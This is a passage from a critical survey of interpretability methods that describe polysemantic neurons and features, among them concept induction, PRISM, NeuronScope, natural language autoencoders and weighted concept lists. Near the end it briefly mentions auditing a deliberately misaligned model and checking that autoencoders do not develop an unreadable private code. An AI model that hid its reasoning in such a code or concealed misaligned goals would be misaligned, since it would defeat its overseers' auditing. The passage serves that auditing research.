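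The study covered 60 units in each of the scene and bird networks, using only the highest range of activation. Participants saw a formula and a set of pictures that showed only the regions that activated the unit. They rated how many of the formula's concepts met a criterion, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). A concept was *aligned* if it appeared in at least some of the visible regions, *precise* if it had the right level of detail, and *relevant* if it helped to distinguish the classes that the network was trained to recognise. The third method in the comparison used a "closed" segmentation model, which recognises only a fixed set of concepts.

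| Network and source of labels | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human labels | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, closed model | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, open-vocabulary model | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human labels from ADE20K | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, closed model | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, open-vocabulary model | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For scenes, the ratings of open-vocabulary formulas and formulas from human labels did not differ significantly. For birds, the open-vocabulary formulas were rated much more relevant. This result was almost certain in advance, because their concepts came mostly from a list of bird species, colours and body parts, which most people would agree help to identify a bird.

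In such studies, a formula can get a high alignment rating without being useful. The closed model got the best alignment ratings for birds because its formulas often consisted of the single word "bird", which is true of every picture in the dataset and therefore useless for telling units apart. Participants also rated "bird" as fairly precise, even when the visible regions showed only heads or wings. Each method also described different units, 20 per network, so some of the differences between methods may be differences between units.

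The study measured what people thought of the descriptions. Participants did not have to predict when a unit would fire or what the network would answer, so the results don't show whether the formulas helped anyone understand the network. Some participants found the task hard. La Rosa and Gilpin think only people who develop or study the models can currently use this type of explanation, because it requires reading logical formulas and knowing the network's task.

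### Concept induction

A user can only list concepts that they think of. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) objects that preset lists rely on the unproven assumption that the categories people choose also suit the network. It proposes *concept induction*, which draws its labels from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.

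The method uses description logic, a family of formal languages for facts such as "every cat is an animal" and "picture 12 contains a cat". From these two facts, a program can deduce that picture 12 contains an animal. Concept induction starts with a collection of such facts, a set P of pictures that activate a neuron and a set N of pictures that don't. It looks for a description that, according to the facts, fits every picture in P and none in N. If it can't find one, it ranks approximate answers by their coverage:

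coverage = (pictures in P that fit + pictures in N that do not fit) / (all pictures in P and N)

For the toy unit, P contains 6 pictures and N contains 14. "Cat" fits three pictures in P and one in N, so its coverage is (3 + 13)/20, or 0.80. The coverage of "(cat OR car) AND NOT night" is (5 + 14)/20, or 0.95. But a description that fits no picture would still get 14/20, or 0.70, and the more N outnumbers P, the closer this figure gets to 1.

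Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, applied the method to a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, kitchens and streets. They examined the 64 neurons of a layer near the output. For each neuron, P contained the pictures that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and N contained those that activated it to at most 20%, so the labels don't cover activations in between.

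The researchers took the pictures from ADE20K and linked them to the hierarchy by matching the names of human-labelled objects to class names. A picture with a labelled door, for example, belongs to the class "door" and to every broader class that contains it. The program can therefore use only labelled objects and their broader classes. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on human labels.

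Each neuron's final label was a single class or two classes joined by AND, such as "shower stall AND cistern". The labels didn't use OR, so they can't list two unrelated meanings of a polysemantic neuron. People can check every step the method took to choose a label, which they can't do when a language model proposes one. This makes the choice of label transparent, but not the network's own computation.

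### Testing the labels on new pictures

Coverage was a poor indicator of whether a label's concepts activate its neuron. It was above 0.95 for every label and reached 0.999 for neuron 60's label, "paper towels AND jar". Yet when the researchers searched Google Images for paper towels and jars, none of the pictures they tested activated that neuron.

The researchers tested each label on pictures found by searching for it. For neuron 1, concept induction proposed "crosswalk", and the search returned 233 pictures. They ran 80% of these through the network and accepted the label if at least 80% of those activated the neuron. For "crosswalk", 89% did, compared with 29% of the pictures found with other neurons' labels. They then used the remaining 47 crosswalk pictures for a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the activations and checks whether those for crosswalks rank higher than chance would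 explain. The average activation was 4.17 for crosswalks and 0.67 for other pictures, a highly significant difference.

Fourteen of the 64 neurons never fired. Twenty of the other 50 had labels that met the 80% requirement, and 19 of these also passed the statistical test. The exception was neuron 0, labeled "building", which fired on 81% of the remaining pictures of buildings but also on 73% of other pictures.

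Dalal and colleagues ran the same tests on labels from two other systems. They gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the names of the objects in both sets of pictures and asked what distinguished the two sets. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a network trained to match pictures with text, selected its labels from 20,000 common English words.

| Source of labels | Neurons that met the 80% requirement | Neurons that also passed the statistical test | Distinct labels among these |
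|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The researchers rate concept induction highest, partly because it produced the most distinct labels, but GPT-4 produced acceptable labels for more neurons. The number of distinct labels is also weak evidence of distinct meanings. Five concept induction labels combine things found in bathrooms, such as "tap AND crapper" and "flusher AND soap dish", and the neurons with these labels may just respond to bathrooms. For neuron 8, concept induction produced "shower stall AND cistern" and GPT-4 produced "bathroom". In the final test, every picture found with either label activated the neuron.

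A label can also pass when the neuron fires on many other things. Neuron 43 passed with the label "central reservation", the strip that divides a highway. It fired on 98% of the pictures of central reservations in the final test, but also on 85% of the other pictures. The tests only require the neuron to fire on most pictures that fit the label and to respond more strongly to them than to the rest, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars could easily pass with the label "cats".

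In a separate experiment, Dalal and colleagues showed participants two groups of pictures, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, and asked which of two lists of concepts better described the difference. They analysed answers from 265 people, who preferred GPT-4's lists to those from concept induction 63% of the time, but preferred lists written by people to GPT-4's 69% of the time. For the bakeries, concept induction listed only objects, while GPT-4 identified the kind of place. The lists described groups of pictures, not neurons, so the experiment only measured which wording people find accurate.

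### What ConceptLens shows a user

Dalal and colleagues built some of these labels into *ConceptLens*, an online tool for the same ten-scene network. The user uploads a picture or chooses one from a gallery, and the tool displays a bar chart of the concepts it detects, with an "error margin" for each. The researchers intend a low percentage to indicate high confidence.

The error margin is the share of pictures without the concept that still activate the neuron above a given level. For neuron 43 and central reservations, it is 85% if any activation counts, but 3% if the activation must exceed 60% of the neuron's maximum. Combining neurons also reduces the error margin. Neuron 22 fires on 55% of pictures without a skyscraper, but it and three other skyscraper neurons fire together on only 13%. The combination also misses more skyscrapers, because the four neurons fire together on 81% of the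 pictures with one, compared with 99% for neuron 22 alone.

The margins do not always hold for other pictures. The researchers compared the figures from Google Images with those from 1,050 ADE20K pictures, for which online workers had filled in missing labels. At 40% of maximum activation, the margin for central reservations fell from 20% to 15%, but the margin for crosswalks rose from 1.5% to 9.8%.

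A more serious problem is that the chance of a wrong detection depends on how common the concept is, as well as on the percentage. The neuron labelled "buffet" has a margin of 12.4% at one level of activation, which Dalal and colleagues incorrectly interpret as meaning that at most about 12.4% of detections are wrong. Suppose 10 pictures in 1,000 show a buffet and all 10 activate the neuron. If 12.4% of the other 990 also activate it, there are about 123 false detections, so more than nine in ten detections are wrong. A user who took 12.4% as the chance of error would trust the tool far too much. Dalal and colleagues report no study of how people interpret these percentages.

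## Descriptions written as one phrase or several

Every formula so far uses concepts from a list compiled in advance. A language model can write a description in its own words, so it can name a concept outside any such list. This matters most for language networks, whose units may respond to contrasts, legal phrasing or the start of a code comment. No collection of texts has labels for everything these units might detect.

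### A phrase for every neuron in GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. Both models come from OpenAI, where the researchers worked. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages that activate a neuron strongly, along with the activation on each *token* (a word or part of a word). It writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
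2. GPT-4 then receives the description and some passages without their activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The result is the *simulation score*. It is 1 if the two sets of activations rise and fall together perfectly, and around 0 if the description doesn't help predict the activations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one of the resulting phrases, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a fifth-layer neuron that GPT-4 described as firing on citations. The neuron's real activations on a passage citing the Testament of Moses fit this description.

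Most phrases scored much lower. The researchers described all 307,200 neurons, and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average score as 0.15. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a phrase that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers. Descriptions written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low. Even the high scores may overstate how accurate the phrases are, since *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found the best-scoring ones far from faithful.

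According to OpenAI, a short phrase may fail to describe a neuron because the neuron is highly polysemantic, or because it represents a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. The score does not distinguish between these cases, and a low score can also mean that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern.

### Why one phrase fails a polysemantic unit

A single phrase for a unit with two meanings tends to cover only one of them or to be vague enough to cover both. The toy unit shows how each kind of phrase affects the simulation score. Suppose the unit's activation is 1 when it fires, the predicted activation is 1 when a picture fits the description, and both are 0 otherwise. Suppose also that five of the 12 "other things" are animals or vehicles, such as dogs and bicycles.

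| Description | Pictures that fit | Of these, unit fires on | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 4 | 3 | 0.49 |
| animals and vehicles | 12 | 5 | 0.31 |
| cats; cars | 7 | 5 | 0.66 |

For a unit that fires on cats and cars, the description "cats" misses the cars. The vaguer "animals and vehicles" covers both meanings but scores lowest in this example, and it wrongly predicts that the unit will also fire on dogs and bicycles.

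*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that GPT-4 often used general terms where more specific ones would have fitted the data better. But a phrase can also be too broad for a unit with one meaning, so a broad phrase is not a sign of polysemanticity. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and then revised its phrase using the neuron's activations on them. For the toy unit, a picture of a dog would show that "animals" is too broad.

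A description can also miss a meaning because GPT-4 saw no examples of it. The descriptions scored best when GPT-4 worked from only the five examples that activated the neuron most strongly, and adding weaker ones lowered the score. If cats activate a neuron slightly more than cars do, all five examples may be about cats. In that case, asking GPT-4 for a list of meanings would not help, because it would have no examples about cars.

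### PRISM gives each unit five labels

PRISM, the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, therefore looks at more examples and sorts them before describing them. It works as follows:

1. **Sample.** The program runs the network on a large collection of web text, cut into excerpts of 512 tokens, and averages the unit's activation over each excerpt. It takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of these averages.
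2. **Cluster.** A second model converts each excerpt into a vector, placing similar texts close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the vectors into five clusters.
3. **Label.** Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from Google, receives the 20 excerpts with the highest activations in each cluster, with the most active passages in brackets, and writes a label for what they share.
4. **Compare.** The program measures how similar the five labels are on average. A low average suggests that the unit has several meanings.

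OpenAI had listed one neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

The number of clusters is fixed at five, so a unit gets five labels whether it has one meaning or eight. Giving five labels to a unit with one meaning should do little harm if the labels are nearly the same. But the clustering groups excerpts by their overall topic, while a unit may respond to a single word. Excerpts that activate a neuron for "Monday" might split into sport, cooking and law. The labels will be alike only if Gemini describes Monday rather than these topics.

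The method is also slow. Describing a unit takes about nine minutes on one processor, so describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL this way would take more than five years.

### How much comes from picking the best label

To test a label, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts containing the concept the label names, then compared the unit's activations on these texts with its activations on 1,000 ordinary ones. They scored the label with *AUC*, the measure Bykov and colleagues used for formulas. AUC is how often a text with the concept activates the unit more than an ordinary text does, and guessing would score 0.5.

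The researchers tested about 60 units in each of four networks. They compared PRISM with methods that write one description per unit. For GPT-2 XL, they used Bills and colleagues' phrases, and for the other three networks, they used a method that also considers the unit's effect on the output.

| Units | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
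| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, sparse autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For GPT-2 XL, the best label scores far higher than the single phrase. But this compares the best of five attempts with one attempt, and the best of five would tend to be higher even if all the labels were equally poor. Two checks, which the researchers ran to see whether the labels fit their units at all, give an idea of how much:

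| Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own labels | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Labels written for randomly grouped sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Labels taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Labels taken from other neurons average 0.52, close to guessing, as expected. But the best of five of these wrong labels scores 0.65, about the same as Bills and colleagues' phrases, which score 0.64.

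PRISM's labels contain information, since both of their scores are well above those of the wrong labels. It is less clear how much they improve on a single phrase. The best PRISM label beats the single phrase by 0.21, and choosing the best among wrong labels adds 0.13, but we can't subtract one from the other because the effect of choosing depends on how much the labels vary in quality. It would have been fairer to give the older method five attempts as well, or to choose the best label using one set of texts and score it on another. On the average score, which involves no choosing, the two methods are practically equal.

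The average is also closer to what a reader gets, because someone who sees five labels doesn't know which one is best without running the test.

Five labels as good as the single phrase could still be much more informative than the phrase if each covered a different meaning. AUC can't show this because it tests one label at a time. As in Dalal and colleagues' tests, "cats" can score well even if the unit also fires on cars. The comparison doesn't measure how much of a unit's firing the five labels cover together.

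The labels also apply mainly to strong activations. For excerpts from the lowest quarter of a unit's activations, the average label scored 0.53 and the best of five scored 0.69, about the same as labels for random sentences. La Rosa and colleagues found that formulas for activations near zero in image networks were also mostly uninformative.

### Different labels do not always mean different meanings

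PRISM measures polysemanticity by how much a unit's labels differ, so the measure is only meaningful if the labels are right. For the Llama neurons, the five labels were almost as different from one another as labels drawn at random from different neurons. The researchers take this to mean that Llama's descriptions are more diverse than those of other models. But the average Llama label has an AUC of 0.52, the same as the wrong labels for GPT-2 XL. Five wrong labels would probably differ too, so these neurons may be very polysemantic or just badly described.

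Similar labels are no guarantee of quality either. Gemma's sparse autoencoder features had the most similar labels of the four groups, which suggests a single meaning, but their average AUC was only 0.43. (The formula for AUC in the paper counts ties as failures, which could lower the score of a feature that is silent on most texts.)

The researchers also had a co-author label each cluster for six units without seeing Gemini's labels, and rate how polysemantic each unit seemed. These ratings correlated highly with the automatic measure. For one unit, both Gemini and the co-author mentioned measurements of time in nearly every label. For another, both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but only the co-author mentioned encryption and only Gemini mentioned personal experiences. Gemini also tended to include the context in which the highlighted words appeared, which could make one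 meaning look like several.

The comparison used only six units and one co-author, too few to establish much. The co-author also worked from the same clusters as Gemini, so the comparison could not reveal a mistake in the clustering or a meaning missing from the sample. It tested whether a person and a language model summarise the same texts similarly, not whether the labels help anyone predict what the network will do.

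### NeuronScope refines each phrase against the activations

PRISM writes each label once, without revising it. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that revises the phrases. It also separates meanings at a different stage, by sorting statements about the neuron, whereas PRISM sorts the texts that activate the neuron.

First, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes broad explanations that include every plausible pattern. It then splits these into statements with one condition each, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering program groups similar statements and keeps the most central one from each group. Unlike PRISM's clustering program, this one does not fix the number of groups in advance.

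GPT-4o then tries to improve each remaining phrase. It receives the earlier versions with their simulation scores and writes eight new candidates, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. This happens up to five times, after which more rounds bring little gain. For the scoring, a version of Llama trained to predict activations does the simulation.

Liu and colleagues tested four layers in each of three language models, using the 200 neurons per layer that were active most often.

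| Model | Phrases per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Refinement raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, but some of this gain may again come from choosing the highest scorers. The program chooses among up to 40 candidates by their scores on held-out texts, and Liu and colleagues don't describe a separate set of texts for the final score. If the same texts were used for both, some phrases will have been chosen because they happened to suit those texts.

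The comparison also doesn't test whether several phrases are better than one, because both versions in the table split the meanings in the same way and differ only in the refinement. Liu and colleagues show a single-phrase method's descriptions of five neurons next to their own, but give no scores.

### Good phrases can still make a poor list

Liu and colleagues aim for each phrase to score as high as possible on the texts that activate the neuron because of that phrase's concept. "Cats" therefore only has to account for the activations caused by cats. On the toy unit, "cats" scores 0.83 when tested on the three cats that activate the unit and the 14 pictures that don't, compared with 0.49 on all 20 pictures. The score is higher because the test leaves out the cars and the sofa, so "cats" would score 0.83 even if the list had no phrase for cars.

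The published scores may not work this way. The appendix defines the score on a held-out set of texts without limiting it to one concept, and the system clusters statements, so it never assigns texts to concepts. But scoring each phrase on all the texts has the opposite problem, because each phrase would lose points for not covering what the others cover. For the toy unit, "cats" would get 0.49 and "cars" 0.34, an average of 0.41, while the list "cats; cars" gets 0.66.

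Either way, the list has not been tested as a whole. A simple test would be to predict that the unit fires whenever at least one phrase applies, and compare these predictions with the real activations. This would penalise both a missing meaning and a phrase that is too broad.

Such a test might have caught a mistake in one of the paper's own examples. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, GPT-4o first wrote three explanations: words like "calculate" and "compute", the start of code comments, and faulty or incomplete code. The final list has six phrases, all about code, and omits calculation, the first pattern GPT-4o reported. Two of the six phrases are about the start of a comment and two are about wrong or unfinished code, so six is a poor estimate of how many meanings the neuron has.

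Another neuron also shows the problem of broad concepts. A single-phrase method described it as responding to US cities, often university towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope's three phrases are the word "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions or events, and the names of any towns in the world. Rolla fits all three phrases, which describe one concept at three levels of detail. They lead to different predictions about whether the neuron would fire on, say, a small village in Portugal.

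### Models trained to describe their own features

PRISM and NeuronScope both need many example texts for every unit. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe a unit directly from its direction in the network. They used sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B that an automatic method had already described with phrases. During training, the model received a feature's direction in place of a word's vector and learned to produce the existing phrase.

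On 1,550 features left out of training, the trained Llama's phrases had an average simulation score of 0.451. Copying the phrase of the most similar training feature scored 0.337, so the model had learned to do more than copy. Existing phrases like those used to train the model scored 0.433, slightly lower than the model's own.

This is possible because the existing phrases contain many mistakes. For one feature that fires on expressions like "rather than" and "not", the existing phrase was about computational or algorithmic processes, while the trained model produced one about indicating comparisons or contrasts. Li and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a language model had rated the new phrase completely wrong. They attributed 43.5% of these to poor existing phrases and only about 27% to the trained model.

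Li and colleagues also tested whether a model can describe itself better than another model can. A trained Qwen3 8B scored 0.406, below Llama's 0.451, but a much larger Llama scored 0.452 after they trained a conversion between the two Llamas' vectors. On whole activation vectors, which were not part of the training, the smaller Llama did clearly better, scoring 0.497 against 0.338. The researchers attribute the pattern to how similar the two models' activations are.

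For polysemantic units, the main advance is speed. Once trained, the model needs no example texts to describe a new feature, and training on less than 1% of the features was enough to reach 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure. But it learned from one phrase per feature and writes one phrase per feature, so it was not trained to separate meanings. The method also performed poorly on directions outside the main stream of vectors that passes from layer to layer. Ordinary neurons like those in GPT-2 lie outside that stream, so the method may not yet work for the units that most need several phrases.

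Li and colleagues hope people without special training could one day ask a model about its internals in ordinary conversation. They warn that such answers could lead users to overestimate how trustworthy the model is. They tested neither possibility with users.

### Describing a whole activation state

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that turns all the activations at one layer on one token into a few short paragraphs. These paragraphs describe what the network represents at one point in one text, whereas a unit's description covers which inputs activate that unit.

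A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the network under study. The first converts the activation vector h into a text, and the second converts the text back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the text has to preserve as much information about h as possible. The measure of success is

variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean vector).

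A text that carried no information would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8. In principle, the two models in an autoencoder could develop a code that people can't read. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on plain English descriptions, written by another language model, of what a language model might be processing at the end of a passage. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the autoencoders' descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

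Describing the whole state of a layer avoids some of the trouble with polysemantic units. If a neuron fires for both cats and cars, we can't tell from its activation alone which is present, but we may be able to tell from the other neurons in the layer. The description can then include the cat and leave out the car. It still doesn't show what the neuron responds to in general, and the researchers can't trace a sentence in the description back to the part of the activation that produced it.

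One experiment suggests that the descriptions capture something the network uses. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, also changing "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese. They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

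But the descriptions contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved. The variance explained is therefore a poor guide to whether a given sentence is true. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning or suspects this way.

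Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers looked for training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers, and found some. In another test, AI agents had to find the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behavior. The descriptions helped them do this even without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help.

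The researchers and AI agents in these investigations knew that details in the descriptions might be wrong. A newcomer may read them less cautiously, especially since Anthropic's announcement for a general audience, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

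## Descriptions written as weighted sums and programs

A true-or-false description leaves out how strongly a unit fires. The formula "cat OR car" treats cats and cars alike, even if the unit responds twice as strongly to cats. For text, such a formula can also miss word order. A formula based only on which words occur cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Weighted lists add the strength of the response, while graphs, rules and programs can specify order and context.

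Activation strength matters because weaker activations also affect the output. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the effect on the network's answers. On average, the 10% of pictures that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 31% of its total effect.

### Weighted lists of concepts

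A *linear explanation* predicts a unit's activation by adding up weighted concepts:

predicted activation = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the probability that the picture contains a concept, and each w is that concept's weight. The published examples also add a constant. Oikarinen and Weng took the p's either from existing labels, where they are always 0 or 1, or from SigLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.

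They learned the weights in two steps. The first considers all the concepts at once and looks for the weights that minimise

(total squared error of the predictions) + λ × (size of the weights).

The second term pushes most weights to zero, and λ controls how strongly. This alone did not reliably produce lists of about five concepts, so the second step builds a short list one concept at a time. Each time, it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights from the first step, adds the one that helps most and recalculates all the weights on the list. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no candidate raises the correlation with the real activations by at least 0.02 on pictures set aside for this purpose. The average list length ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 concepts, depending on the network.

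Suppose the toy unit's activation is 4 on each daytime cat, 2 on each daytime car and on the sofa, and 0 on everything else. Here is how well several descriptions correlate with these activations:

| Description | Correlation |
|---|---|
| cat | 0.71 |
| cat OR car | 0.69 |
| 2.8 × cat + 1.2 × car | 0.76 |
| (cat OR car) AND NOT night | 0.90 |
| 3.6 × cat + 2.2 × car − 3.1 × night | 0.94 |

The weights in the third row come from average activations, which are 3.0 for the four cats, 1.3 for the three cars and about 0.2 for the other pictures, so a cat adds 2.8 and a car adds 1.2. "Cat OR car" covers more of the unit's firing than "cat" but scores slightly lower, because it predicts the same activation for cats and cars.

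The last two rows are wrong in different ways. The formula is right for the night pictures but can't distinguish cats from cars. The weighted list distinguishes them but must subtract the same amount for night from both, so it predicts 0.7 for the cat at night and −0.7 for the car, when both should be 0. A weighted sum can't express a condition that switches the unit off completely. The published method would probably also miss the version with "night", because it picks its candidates from the highest weights, and negative weights come last.

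### How weighted lists compare with labels and formulas

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared weighted lists with logical formulas on two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A version of SigLIP estimated the probability that each concept was in each picture, and a program turned these probabilities into predicted activations. For formulas, the program multiplied the probabilities for AND and used the corresponding probability rules for OR and NOT.

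| Description | Concepts per neuron | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Broden label | 1 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Formula of Broden labels | up to 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Five formulas of Broden labels | up to 15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One ImageNet label, chosen by AUC | 1 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Formula of ImageNet labels, chosen by AUC | up to 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Weighted ImageNet label | 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
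| Weighted list of ImageNet labels | 4.4 and 2.0 on average | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Weighted list, SigLIP | 4.7 and 1.8 on average | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The Broden rows are at a disadvantage because Broden lacks many of the animal species that these networks recognise. The rows with ImageNet labels allow a fairer comparison, and the weighted lists still do better. But Oikarinen and Weng fitted their lists to minimise squared error, which is nearly the same as maximising the correlation used for the test, while the formulas were chosen for a high AUC or IoU.

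In ViT-B/16, a single weighted label scores 0.27, far above any of the formulas. Multiplying one concept by a weight doesn't change its correlation, so this advantage must come from how the method chooses the concept: it selects one that fits the whole range of activations. Adding more concepts helps more in ResNet-50, where it raises the score from 0.18 to 0.29.

The SigLIP lists may also benefit from a judge that resembles the model that helped write them. When Oikarinen and Weng used a different judge, the lists' score in ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, which was still the best result. Even the higher score, a correlation of 0.38, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. When they replaced real activations with predicted ones, the lists scored 0.07, where 0 is the score for always predicting the average and 1 is the score for perfect prediction.

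The lists are at least quick to produce. Describing a layer of ResNet-50 took about an hour, compared with 92 hours for a search over formulas of Broden labels.

These descriptions can also reveal meanings that a single label misses. One neuron in ResNet-50 activates strongly for snow and skiing and less strongly for dogs, but the single-label methods identified only the snow. Sled dogs may connect the two meanings. Another neuron is described as "2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument", while an older method labeled it "lobster".

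The weights are easy to misread, though, because an object gets the weight of every term it fits. For the lobster neuron, the SigLIP version is "4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument". A lobster is both seafood and a crustacean, so its total weight is 7.83, roughly twice that of a wind instrument, much as in the first list. A reader who compared only the crustacean and wind instrument weights would think the two were about equally important.

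### Graphs of trigger words

Weighted lists of this kind don't capture word order. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, described neurons in a language model by the words that trigger them and the context those words need. Suppose a neuron fires on "then" in the passage "We were late. If it rains, then we stay." The method would work as follows:

1. **Shorten.** The program starts with "then", the token with the highest activation, and adds the preceding tokens one by one until the neuron reaches at least half its original activation. This might leave "If it rains, then".
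2. **Find what matters.** It blanks out each remaining token in turn. If only blanking out "If" lowers the activation much, the tokens in between become wildcards, which match anything.
3. **Generalise.** DistilBERT, a small language model, suggests replacements for "If". The program keeps those that preserve at least half the activation, perhaps "When".
4. **Merge.** It combines the patterns from ten passages into a tree that starts at the trigger word and runs backwards through the context. The end of each path stores an activation.
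5. **Predict.** For each token in a new text, the program looks for a matching path. It predicts the highest activation stored on any matching path, or 0 if there is none.

Foote and colleagues did this for every neuron in a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on one processor. They tested the trees on ten other passages per neuron. In the first layer, 67% of the predicted firings were real (precision), and the trees predicted 84% of the real firings (recall). In the last layer, precision fell to 38% and recall to 68%. A list of trigger words with no context did worse overall, with a precision of 45% in the first layer and 20% in the last.

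These figures may be optimistic. The test passages also came from the 20 that activated each neuron most, so they are a weak test for false alarms in ordinary text. The model's design discourages polysemantic neurons, and Foote and colleagues expect other models to be harder.

When a neuron has several meanings, its graph often splits into separate pieces. One graph has three, for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase about something "fun, over the top" and a Swedish phrase. But separate pieces don't always indicate separate meanings. Another neuron fires on many apparently unrelated words when they appear in a repeated sequence. The word "repetition" describes this neuron, but a graph of exact words can only list examples. The formula for the image unit that detected vertical rails had the same problem.

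The graph that people see also differs from the tree that makes the predictions. The program removes the wildcards to simplify the graph, so a reader would see only "If" or "When" leading to "then", which suggests that any number of words can come between them. In the tree, each wildcard stands for exactly one token, so a longer gap would need its own path. The graph could therefore lead a reader to different predictions from the tree's, and the precision and recall figures apply to the tree.

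Researchers still use the method because it takes little compute. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used an improved version and described it as much less expressive than phrases written by a language model. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) applied it to features that represent whole steps of reasoning.

### Rules about order, absence and number

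Foote and colleagues worked from examples of text, which makes it hard to notice words that stop a unit from firing. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead derived rules from the network's weights in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They studied *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns attention weights, which add up to 1, to that token and the earlier ones, then passes on a mix of their information in those proportions.

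The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the heads in GPT-2 small. They then calculated which pairs of tokens attract attention to each other, and whether the information passed on raises or lowers each feature's activation. This gave three types of rule:

- **A pair in order.** One feature fires on "then" if "If" came earlier.
- **An absence.** Another fires on "com" after "://", as in a web address, but fires less if "twitter" also appears. Since the weights add up to 1, attention to "twitter" leaves less for "://".
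- **A count.** A third tends to fire more strongly when "games" has appeared several times.

The researchers tested the absence rules by inserting the interfering words into texts that activated the features. The activations fell, and fell further as the researchers added more copies.

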